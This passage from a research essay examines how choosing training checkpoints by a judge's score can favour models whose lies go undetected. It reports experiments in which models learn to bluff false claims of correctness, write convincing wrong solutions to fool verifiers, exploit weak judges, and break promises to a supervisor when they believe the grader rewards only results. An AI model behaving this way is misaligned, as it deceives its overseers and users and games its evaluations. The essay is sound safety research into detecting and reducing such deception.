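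So the sign of the correlation matters more than anything else in the formula, and it depends on how the checkpoints differ. If they differ only in how well they disguise their lies, *ρ* is 1. If they differ only in how often they lie, and the judge accepts honest answers more readily than lies, *ρ* is −1. When they differ in both ways, by small amounts that are independent of each other, the score formula implies that *ρ* is positive if

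$$d\,\sigma_q > \sigma_d\,\sqrt{(1-q)(h+q-1)}$$

where *σ_d* and *σ_q* are the standard deviations of the deception and detection rates across checkpoints, and the other letters stand for averages. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of honest answers and catches half the lies. If 30% of answers are lies, the detection rate has to vary about 1.5 times as much as the deception rate before the top score favours undetected deception. If only 10% are lies, it has to vary about 4.5 times as much. Choosing by score is therefore safer in a run where lying is rare, and riskier in one where every checkpoint lies a lot and some have become good at it.

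The formula is only a rough guide. It can overestimate the shift because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Choosing among twenty of them may exert no more selection than choosing among five independent ones, which would make the shift in the example about 3.5 points instead of 5.6. The formula also assumes a normal distribution, which can make it underestimate the shift by much more. In the four-phase example, where the correlation is about 0.4, it gives a rise of about 11 points, but the real rise is 44 because one checkpoint has most of the undetected deception and also the highest score.

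### Luck in the top score

Some of the winner's lead is pure chance. If a checkpoint's true acceptance rate is 85% and the developer tests it on 500 questions, its measured score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{500}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. Twenty equally good checkpoints, each tested on its own 500 questions, will produce a top score about 1.87 × 1.6 = 3 points too high. The developer would see a checkpoint that scores 88% and believe that it had beaten the rest, although all of them are the same.

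The winning checkpoint's score is less inflated if every checkpoint answers the same questions, as in the PragReST project, and the developer can remove the inflation by scoring that checkpoint again on new questions.

This kind of luck is unrelated to deception. It makes the choice between equal checkpoints random and weakens selection between checkpoints that really differ. If true scores vary by 3 points and the noise is 1.6 points, a correlation of 0.3 between the true score and undetected deception falls to about 0.26 for the measured score. A longer test reduces the noise, so the choice follows the judge's standards more closely, which makes it slightly worse if the judge gives higher scores to well-disguised lies.

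Rescoring the winning checkpoint on new questions doesn't undo the shift toward undetected deception either. If the checkpoint won because the judge misses its lies, the same judge will miss its lies on the new questions too, and its score will stay high.

### Choosing at random from the best few

A developer who doesn't fully trust the judge can rely less on its scores by picking at random from the few highest-scoring checkpoints. This is a version of quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an alternative to AI systems that always take the action with the highest expected value. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected value, and picks at random from the top fraction.

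The attraction is a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing what is wrong with the ranking. With twenty checkpoints, a purely random pick chooses each one with probability 1/20. A random pick from the top quarter chooses each of the top five with probability 1/5, and the rest never. No checkpoint's chance has gone up by more than a factor of four, so the expected amount of any harm is at most four times the average over all twenty. In general, if the developer picks from the top fraction *f*,

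$$E[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{f}\times \text{average harm without selection}$$

For actions, MIRI gives corresponding limits of 10 times the ordinary harm for a pick from the top 10% and 100 times for a pick from the top 1%. Taylor also showed that quantilization is the best strategy that keeps harm within such a limit.

If undetected deception averages 5% across 20 checkpoints, a random pick from the top-scoring quarter has an expected level of at most 20%, four times the average. It reaches 20% only if all the undetected deception is in those five checkpoints. Taking only the top scorer raises the multiplier from 4 to 20, which puts the limit at 100% and so rules nothing out.

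Under the normal assumption, a random pick from the top five of twenty checkpoints scores about 1.21 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.87 for the top scorer, so the developer gives up about a third of the gain in score. The expected shift in undetected deception also falls by about a third, from 5.6 points to 3.6 in the earlier example. Random choice has little advantage here, since a developer could get the same result by saving fewer checkpoints. It is most useful where the normal assumption fails and one or two checkpoints at the very top have exploited the judge far more than the others.

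MIRI also lists weaknesses of quantilizers that apply to choosing checkpoints. The guarantee is relative to the starting distribution, so if the average checkpoint is already badly deceptive, a limit of four times the average is not reassuring. Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A developer who picks from the top quarter, continues training from that checkpoint and then picks from the top quarter again has a combined multiplier of up to 16, and after a few rounds the limit is too high to be useful.

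### Experiments that vary the strength of selection

In a game from the 2018 debate paper by Irving and colleagues, a weak judge has to classify an image after seeing only a few of its pixels. Researchers have since repeated the game using a quantilizer, whose adjustable setting let them vary how hard a player selects evidence for the judge.

They divided each image into 36 cells and trained a small network to recognise the image from four cells chosen at random. This network was the judge, and in the main experiment they froze it. In the version without an opponent, the player names a class, such as the digit 7, and shows the judge four cells as evidence. At the weakest setting, the player shows four random cells and names the class that the judge scores highest on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four. At the strongest setting, it picks the combination of class and cells that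 makes the judge most confident. In the debate version, an opponent picks half of the cells to try to lower the judge's confidence in the player's class.

Without an opponent, harder selection made the player's answers less accurate on all six sets of images. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points on ordinary handwritten digits and by 22.8 points, from 94.7% to 72.0%, on digits that the researchers had altered so that simple statistics no longer revealed the answer. No selection strength beat random evidence by more than 0.17 points. With an opponent, accuracy at full strength ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above accuracy with random evidence.

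No player in this experiment learned anything and the judge never changed, so the whole loss came from selection. This is evidence against the view that only training can make a test unreliable. But the selection pressure was far stronger than in a choice among twenty checkpoints, since the player could search tens of thousands of combinations for every image. Random evidence was also unusually good here, because the weak judge mostly favours the right class when averaged over every set of four cells. The researchers warn that this won't hold in general, since random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it.

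The researchers also trained judges on the evidence that players selected. On altered pictures of clothing, the player's accuracy without an opponent was then 75.5%, compared with 50.6% with the frozen judge, although the comparison isn't exact because this player searched only 1,296 combinations. Adding an opponent no longer gave any meaningful advantage. The opponent had probably helped the frozen judge mainly by keeping the player away from the rare combinations that fooled it, which was unnecessary once the judge had been trained on such combinations.

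Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a way of training models, ran an experiment with language models that comes closer to choosing a checkpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each one was to be correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if someone drew *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest score, for *n* from 1 to 20. If *r* is a solution's rank among *N*, with the highest-scoring one at rank *N*, its chance of selection is

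$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and *n* = 20, best-of-*n* picks the top-ranked solution about a third of the time and one of the top five about 88% of the time. So it falls between always taking the top scorer and picking at random from the best few.

Harder selection had opposite effects on accuracy in two tasks, although the same model wrote the solutions and the same judge scored them. On ten competitive programming questions, it lowered the share of correct solutions. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer a rule from examples, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Solutions the judge scored higher were more likely to be correct on the puzzles, but this didn't hold for its highest-scored programming solutions. The judge's scores rose in both tasks, so a developer with no answer key couldn't have used them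 to tell whether accuracy was rising or falling.

Adding a critic that attacks each solution before the judge decides removed this effect on the programming questions. The judge accepted fewer solutions, and more of the selected ones were correct. A critic also reduced the effect on a set of formal proofs. Letting the solver rebut the critic for one round helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs. Letting the solver think at greater length, to match the extra text of a debate, didn't account for the gains on programming and puzzles, though on proofs it worked better than debate.

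Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference to accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mostly when the judge's scores are averaged over them, and that picking the most damaging one adds little except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A developer who wants critics to attack each checkpoint's answers before the judge scores them might therefore try averaging scores over several critiques before looking for a stronger critic.

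The main results cover only 28 questions, which Arcadia Alignment chose because Sonnet got them right at most 60% of the time. The pattern was similar with other judges and on 30 questions chosen more randomly. Like Zhou's experiment, this one measured wrong answers, not deceptive ones.

Like Zhou's choice among 16 programs, best-of-20 picks a new winner for each question, so a wrong solution can win because of a one-off mistake by the judge. When scoring a checkpoint, such mistakes mostly average out across questions, so a checkpoint benefits from a trick that fools the judge repeatedly. Arcadia Alignment point out that reinforcement learning may produce such tricks and that their method can't detect them.

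## The case for not choosing by score at all

A developer who doesn't trust the score can stop using it to choose checkpoints. They can fix the number of training steps before the run starts, deploy an even mixture of checkpoints, or try to make training stable enough that they can use the last checkpoint. Each option removes the advantage that the score gives to well-disguised lies, but also gives up the score's benefit in runs where the more honest checkpoints tend to score higher.

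### Fixing the stopping step in advance

In the four-phase cycle, the model lies in 10% of its answers in phases A and B and in 70% in phases C and D. A developer who chooses the training step in advance, without knowing the timing of the cycle, is equally likely to get either rate. The expected deception rate is 40%, but the deployed checkpoint's rate will be 30 percentage points lower or higher.

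If a run drifts, the developer needs to stop before the turning point, but can't see it without correct answers. They could look for it on a related task that has an answer key and reuse the step number, but a step that is safe with one judge and learning rate may be far too late with another. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to exploit a weakened judge sooner than the standard one. Debate also took longer than single-player training to reach its best accuracy, because the researchers had cut its learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions.

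The step also has to stay fixed. A developer who tries training for 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps and keeps whichever final model scores best is again choosing by score, among three checkpoints.

### An even mixture

The argument for a mixture comes from a classical result about repeated games. A player's regret is how much better it would have done, on average per round, by playing its best single strategy throughout. A no-regret learner is a player whose regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

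Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analysed a simple learner of this kind. It keeps a weight for each of its *n* strategies, lowers each weight after every round according to the loss that strategy would have suffered, and plays each strategy with a probability proportional to its weight. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its regret after *T* rounds is at most

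$$\Delta_T = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}} + \frac{\ln n}{T}$$

With 1,000 strategies and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.04. Freund and Schapire credit Hannan, Blackwell and others with algorithms that have similar properties.

Now let two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the prover's expected payoff when the prover plays *x* and the verifier plays *y*, and write *x̄* and *ȳ* for their average strategies over the run. If their regrets are at most *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, then

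$$\max_x V(x,\bar y) - \varepsilon_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(x_t,y_t) \;\le\; \min_y V(\bar x,y) + \varepsilon_2$$

The left half restates the prover's regret, and the right half restates the verifier's. Together they imply that neither player can gain more than *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ by switching from its average strategy, so the average strategies approach an equilibrium as the regrets shrink.

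The strategies in use at any given moment need not approach equilibrium. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of no-regret learners in continuous time. They proved that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every strategy gets some probability, then almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. A measure of the players' distance from equilibrium stays constant, so they keep circling it. These learners include the replicator dynamics that produced oscillation in the inspection game.

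That game has the same incentives as a zero-sum game with rescaled payoffs, so both results apply to it even though it isn't itself zero-sum. A long cycling run would keep moving above and below the equilibrium rates without settling. With the earlier numbers, an even mixture of its checkpoints would lie in about 20% of answers.

That 20% deception rate is the main weakness of the remedy. Averaging gets the developer to the equilibrium, so if the equilibrium involves lying, the averaged prover lies too. Averaging guarantees that no verifier can push the prover's payoff far below its equilibrium level, which is good for the prover but not necessarily for the user. To reduce deception, the developer has to change the game. In the inspection example, making each check use a quarter of the resources would reduce deception from 20% to 5%.

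In the four-phase cycle, an even mixture lies in 40% of its answers, which is less than phase C, the top scorer in the training log, but more than A or B. If the lies are all equally hard to spot, phase D's strict verifier would miss 8 lies per hundred answers from the mixture, and phase C's lax one would miss 38. But a developer who had the strict verifier could have used it to pick A or B. The mixture is the better option only for someone who has no judge reliable enough to choose a checkpoint.

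The checkpoints also have to represent the whole run. If the developer saves one every 1,000 steps and the cycle also takes 1,000 steps, every checkpoint comes from the same phase, so the mixture doesn't average over the cycle. Saving at random steps avoids this.

Game-playing programs already use mixtures of this kind. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes a method for games such as poker that trains an extra network to imitate the average strategy, because only the average converges. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) instead keeps the network from every iteration, draws one at the start of each game, with later ones more likely, and uses it for the whole game. A company could similarly draw a language model checkpoint at the start of each conversation, but it would have to keep many copies of a large model ready to run, whereas the poker networks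 are small. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proposed training mixtures of image generators, and memory usually limited each mixture to five generators or fewer.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem's conditions don't hold for large networks. Freund and Schapire's learner has a finite list of strategies and receives, after every round, the loss each would have incurred, whereas a language model receives only the judge's scores for the few answers it wrote. The list of possible answers is also far too long. If an answer can run to 500 tokens (word fragments), with 100,000 possibilities for each, the formula requires about 1.3 million rounds on a single question to bring the regret down to 0.1.

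Theorists have relaxed the condition on feedback. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), for example, covers players who see only their own payoffs and their opponent's moves, but it still assumes a zero-sum game with a table of payoffs. A network's weights affect its behaviour in a much less regular way, and gradient training has no general guarantee of low regret. But the cycling carries over, at least in part. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that it occurs in a large class of games without the curvature that the averaging results rely on.

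Prover-verifier games aren't generally zero-sum either, because both players gain when the verifier accepts a correct answer. Outside zero-sum games, averages of no-regret play approach only a broader set of outcomes, called coarse correlated equilibria. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that such an outcome can consist entirely of strategies that are always worse than some alternative. Debate comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, since the critic's reward is one minus the proposer's. But in the Google DeepMind experiments one network played both sides, so every update to one player also changed the other.

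Researchers may prove a result about the average of a model's versions but not deploy that average. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which a language model learns to imitate expert answers by competing with its own earlier versions. The paper's bound is for the average of all the versions, but the algorithm returns the last one.

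### Averaging weights

Averaging the checkpoints' weights and deploying the single resulting network takes fewer resources, but it is different from mixing their behaviour. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if its weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A mixture of these two networks also returns the input unchanged, but the network with their average weights, (0, 0), always returns zero. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are much more alike than this, so averaging their weights may do no damage. But there is no reason to expect the network with the four phases' average weights to lie in 40% of its answers, so the developer would have to measure how often it does.

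*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which replaces a distribution of networks with its mean to save memory, calls the step a heuristic. It often works well. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) tested averaging on image generators, each trained against a network that is itself trained to tell generated images from real ones. They compared a plain average of the weights with an exponential average, which gives older checkpoints less and less weight. Both improved the images, and the exponential average was usually more reliable. Plain averaging over a long stretch could make the images worse, since a run may not keep circling the same point. In theory, the exponential average never quite settles. In a simple game like matching pennies, it keeps circling the equilibrium, although with a typical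 setting the circle is only about a thousandth of the original size.

Yazıcı and colleagues also scored the generators every 10,000 steps and kept the best-scoring checkpoint from each run, so even in their work averaging didn't replace choosing by score.

More recent evidence comes from small games whose equilibria researchers can calculate. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitability, which is how much the players could gain on average by switching to their best response. On variants of poker, rock-paper-scissors and a card game called Goofspiel, the exponential average of a network's weights was often less exploitable than its last checkpoint. This is encouraging for using weight averaging to damp cycles, but a prover that is hard to exploit can still lie as often as the equilibrium allows.

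### Making the last checkpoint good enough

If training settled down, the developer could skip the averaging and keep the last checkpoint. The debate runs of Kenton and colleagues did hold their accuracy for many steps, but only after the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer and lowered the learning rate. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every question, because the judge favoured length. The researchers regard hacking of the judge as the likely default in debate training without such limits, and they acknowledge that a short critique may be unable to explain a subtle error. A developer without an answer key could notice a critic that always wins, but would find it harder to notice a run that had settled on something wrong.

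Theorists have found several ways to stop the circling. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one learning rule brings the current strategy itself to equilibrium, provided that some equilibrium uses every available strategy. A more common approach penalises the player for moving too far from a reference strategy. A fixed reference shifts the point where play settles, so some methods let the reference follow the player. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, uses the player's own running average. Each step ends by moving the new strategy a fraction *β* of the way back to that average:

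$$x_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,x_{t+1/2} + \beta\,\bar x_t$$

*x* with the half-step index is where the learning rule alone would have put the strategy. At every step, the pull multiplies the distance to the average by 1−*β*, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. Savcı proves this only for play that starts near an equilibrium, and finds two ways it can fail.

If the reference lags too far behind the player, the pull towards an outdated strategy makes play collapse into an easily exploited strategy. At conventional settings, this happened in none of 40 runs with a running average and in 10 of 40 with a periodic snapshot, although the two methods did about equally well over the full range of settings. If *β* is too large, the strategy and its average can match and stop changing while both are still clearly exploitable. A developer watching that run would see that it was completely stable and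 might conclude that the last checkpoint was safe.

### The decoupled prover-verifier game

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) offers a stronger reason to trust the end of training, because its game has an equilibrium that a developer would want. It divides the prover's job between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites the solver's work so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the true answer and writes a convincing solution that reaches a different answer.

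Their theorem covers the version in which the verifier commits first and the translator responds. Play is at equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts every correct translated solution, and the verifier gives no credit to any incorrect solution at all. The proof assumes that the developer could train a perfect verifier, so a verifier that moves first will choose a strategy with zero error. If it gave credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution and the error would no longer be zero.

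A faithful translator passes on the solver's mistakes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers. But at equilibrium the verifier would reject those mistakes, so the acceptance rate would equal the solver's accuracy and choosing by score would do no harm. None of this follows before equilibrium, and the theorem neither shows that training reaches equilibrium nor limits the verifier's errors along the way. A checkpoint from halfway through a run could be faithful but paired with a verifier that is easy to fool.

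Kim and Lee's training shows how far from equilibrium the checkpoints can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on grade-school maths for eight rounds. To save computation, they stopped training the translator in each round once its sneaky solutions scored higher with the verifier, on average, than its faithful translations of correct ones. At that point, the verifier is nearly the opposite of the one the theorem describes. They then trained a new verifier on solutions from every round so far, weighting each round twice as heavily as the one before. The sneaky translator needed more steps to reach the stopping point in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. The deception also became neater. For a problem that asks how many books a library lent over two days, the untrained sneaky translator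 added one day twice and wrote that the verifier would be convinced. By the eighth round, it simply gave the second day's figure as the total.

The split limits the damage a bad choice of checkpoint can do. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the full system 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so choosing between equally faithful translators would hardly affect accuracy. The choice could still affect how many errors get past the verifier. The solver is wrong on 43% of the problems, and a translator that makes those answers more convincing will score higher than one that leaves the mistakes easy to see.

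## Do models grow more or less honest during a training run?

The choice of checkpoint affects how much undetected deception a developer deploys only if the checkpoints differ in how often they lie or how often the judge catches their lies. They can differ widely. In one run by Bottman and Oblomkov, a model's honesty on a logic task fell from 99% to 6% and climbed back to 68% within 160 training steps.

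### When a training step favours bluffing

A test can show that a program is faulty but can't show that it is correct, so a reward based on tests will inevitably reward some false claims of correctness. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a three-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles to study this problem under controlled conditions. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. For example, if A and B are facts, A and B together give C, and C gives D, then D follows. If the last rule requires E instead of C, and nothing gives E, then D doesn't follow.

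If the model answers "derivable", it earns a reward of 1 with a valid proof and *b* = 0.6 without one, whether or not the goal follows. If it answers "underivable", it must also give a certificate listing everything that does follow. It earns *r* if a checking program accepts the certificate, and nothing otherwise.

When the goal doesn't follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns *b*. Honesty here means the share of these puzzles on which the model answers "underivable", even if its certificate contains a mistake. Before the reinforcement learning, the checker accepted a fraction *p* = 0.77 of the model's certificates. In the runs of most interest, an accepted certificate earned *r* = 0.737 and a bluff earned *b* = 0.60. An honest attempt therefore earned *pr* = 0.57 on average, so the ratio *pr*/*b* was 0.95.

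Training compares each answer's reward with its group's average, as in the method that Rad and colleagues analysed. If *k* of a group's *n* answers are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts, a bluff beats the average by an expected

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr)$$

This is positive whenever *pr*/*b* is below 1. If these were the only puzzles, each step would make the model more honest when the ratio is above 1 and less honest when it is below.

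But in half of the training puzzles the goal does follow, and "derivable" is the right answer. As the model learns to give that answer where it is true, it also becomes more likely to give it where it is false. With this effect included, a training step raises honesty when *p̃r*/*b* is greater than 1+*κ*, where

$$\kappa = \frac{s\,c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

The terms are as follows.

- *p̃* is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards the puzzles on which the model still gives both verdicts. A puzzle that always gets the same verdict has no weight, because its group of answers offers no comparison between honesty and bluffing.
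- *W_t* and *W_o* measure how undecided the model is. If it answers "underivable" with probability *v*, a puzzle contributes *v*(1−*v*), which is a quarter for a coin flip and zero for a settled verdict. *W_t* adds this up over the puzzles whose goal doesn't follow, and *W_o* over the others.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on puzzles whose goal does follow. It is about 1 here.
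- *s* is how strongly training on puzzles whose goal follows also moves the verdict on the others. At 0 the verdicts would move independently, and at 1 they would move together.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured *s* from the model's gradients, the directions in which each puzzle pushes its weights, and got 1.03. This means that early in training, a push towards "derivable" on any puzzle moves the verdict on nearly all of them. *W_o* was 1.57 times *W_t* at the start, which makes *κ* about 1.03 × 1.57 / 0.6 = 2.7. For honesty to rise from the first step, the ratio needed to exceed 3.7, and none of their runs on this task had a ratio that high.

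The condition gives the direction of a single step. It assumes that steps are small and replaces each puzzle's effect on every other puzzle with an average, so a developer can't use it to predict where the run will end.

### The dip and the recovery

*κ* shrinks quickly. The model soon learns to answer "derivable" whenever the goal follows, so its verdicts on those puzzles become nearly unanimous and *W_o* falls towards zero. In five runs with ratios from 1.07 to 1.6, the condition for rising honesty first held between steps 11 and 18. But honesty kept falling until about step 30, partly because the training algorithm moves the weights along a running average of past updates, which still included the early updates that lowered honesty. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty had dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94% by the first evaluations, and it ended between 94% and 98%.

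A test on code supports this explanation. At a ratio of 1.25, a small coding model labelled 66% of faulty programs as faulty before reinforcement learning, 26% after ten steps and none after thirty, then recovered to 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from its training set, which makes *κ* zero, the figure rose to 92% after ten steps. They did only one such run, though, and the result was worse than the original problem, because the model ended up labelling every correct program as faulty too.

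When the ratio is below 1, the fading of *κ* alone can't restore honesty, because a bluff still earns more reward than an honest attempt. The model also has to get better at writing certificates. The checker rewards only correct certificates, so training improves them and *p* rises. Once *p* passes *b*/*r*, which is 0.814 in the runs at 0.95, honest attempts earn more than bluffs. But the model improves only through the honest attempts it still makes. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the certificates have to improve before bluffing replaces those attempts.

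To test this, they ran a control in which the honest verdict earned *r* at random 77% of the time, whether or not the certificate was correct. The two rewards were equal on average at the start, but the random one did not favour better certificates. The table gives the percentage of honest verdicts in every run at a ratio of 0.95.

| Run | Step 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
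| Checked 1 | 88 | 47 | 30 | 43 | 82 | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| Checked 2 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 81 | 75 | 68 |
| Checked 3 | 90 | 54 | 48 | 71 | 62 | 86 | 89 | 78 |
| Checked 4 | 88 | 58 | 39 | 72 | 69 | 51 | 42 | 83 |
| Random pay 1 | 85 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pay 2 | 86 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random pay 3 | 89 | 48 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random pay 4 | 83 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

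All four checked runs ended between 68% and 85%, while every run with random rewards collapsed. By step 160, *p* had risen to 0.86–0.87 in the checked runs, so the ratio was 1.06 or 1.07.

The choice of checkpoint would have mattered a lot in these runs. In the second checked run, honesty was 6% at step 80 and 81% at step 120. Fixing the stopping step in advance would have been risky, because at step 80 honesty was above 70% in two of the checked runs but 43% and 6% in the other two. These four runs differ only in random seed, which sets the order of the training data.

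A developer can't judge a run by its early honesty either. At a ratio of 0.93, one checked run fell from 67% honest at step 40 to 35% at step 100, while another rose from 40% to 76%.

Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether the bluffing models could still detect which verdicts were false. They trained the probe to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle before the reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly between 92% and 99% of the time, so the models still distinguished the puzzles internally while giving both the same verdict. However, the scores had shifted so far that the probe's original cutoff misclassified most of the underivable puzzles. Even so, simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the false verdicts.

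### What the reward curve shows

A developer watching the reward would probably not have noticed the dip. The payoffs are enough to estimate how the second checked run would have looked on puzzles whose goal doesn't follow. This estimate assumes that the share of honest answers in training equals the honesty measured at each checkpoint, which is only approximately true.

| Checkpoint | Honest verdicts | Average reward | Answers that earn a reward |
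|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99% | 0.57 | 77% |
| Step 80 | 6% | 0.60 | 99% |
| Step 160 | 68% | 0.63 | 91% |

The average reward is higher at each of these points than at the one before, even though honesty collapses and returns in between. The collapse adds only 0.03 to the average reward. With roughly 250 such answers in each training step, the sampling error on the average is about 0.02, so the change would be hard to see without smoothing the curve. Rewards from the other puzzles would obscure it further, because they rise in the same early steps as the model learns to answer "derivable" where that is true.

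The last two columns rank the checkpoints differently. Average reward favours step 160, because by then an honest answer earns more than a bluff. Counting rewarded answers favours step 80, when the model bluffs on nearly every puzzle. The checker never catches a bluff but rejects between 13% and 23% of honest attempts, so lying raises the acceptance rate, in line with the score condition derived earlier. Giving a higher reward for an honest answer that the model can prove therefore helps with choosing a checkpoint as well as with training. The higher reward wouldn't have helped a developer whose budget ran out at step 80, since both measures rank that checkpoint above the starting model.

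Changing the reward during the run may work better than choosing a checkpoint carefully afterwards. In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for the next 100 steps, so none of the checkpoints they evaluated after the cut was a bad choice. However, too generous a ratio causes a different error. Two coding models trained at a ratio of 3 ended up calling about half of correct programs faulty.

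### Honesty that depends on the grader

The logic puzzles are artificial and the models are small. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints from a much larger run, in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities without any safety training. They asked how much a checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preference by fine-tuning. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise the set-up as an evaluation. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where a chosen claim is true. The researchers then trained the checkpoint to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so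 that the checkpoint can't copy behaviour from them.

Teaching a model only that the grader rewards some behaviour would give ambiguous results, because the model might infer that its developers like the behaviour too and adopt it to please them. So the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and gave them opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how far the checkpoint favours what the grader rewards over what its developers want.

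In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a percentage of about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

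The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for some of their other results the researchers use the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

*R*₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the model believes that the grader rewards it, and *R*₂ is the rate when it believes the opposite. For the broken promises, this gives about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the gap grows on either scale.

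These figures make it hard to choose between the two checkpoints, because which one breaks its promise less often depends on what they believe is being graded. If something about a test leads them to believe that honesty is being graded, the late checkpoint breaks its promise less often than the early one and looks like the better choice. If it is then used where it believes only results count, it breaks its promise more than twice as often as the early one would have.

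A more accurate judge wouldn't solve this, because the late checkpoint does behave honestly while it believes that honesty earns reward. Its deception rate *d* is therefore different in the test than in deployment. The developer would have to vary what the checkpoint believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or test it in situations where it doesn't expect anyone to grade honesty.

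The firmer finding is that the model's honesty came to depend much more on the grader over the run. The rise from 40% to 87% is not enough to show that the model became less honest, because the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often before the fine-tuning on documents than it did afterwards under either belief. The researchers suspect that the documents made both copies more honest by mentioning honesty so often. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before the fine-tuning.

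The researchers also tested whether later checkpoints just absorb the documents better, and found that explanation inadequate. Their best evidence comes from trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, setting various authorities against each other. On average over 14 tests, sensitivity to the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was set against. Sensitivity changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Better absorption should have raised sensitivity in both kinds of conflict. The rise in sensitivity to the grader was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

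The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. The promise-breaking result held up on a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Both honesty tests compare only an early and a late checkpoint from a single run, so they don't show how honesty changed in between.

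The model's written reasoning shows some of this change, but not reliably. In its reasoning, the late checkpoint often said explicitly that it was choosing to break the promise, and earlier research on the same run found that reasoning about graders became more common as training went on. But on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about the grader in almost the same share of transcripts, between 30% and 32%.

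### Lies that become harder to catch

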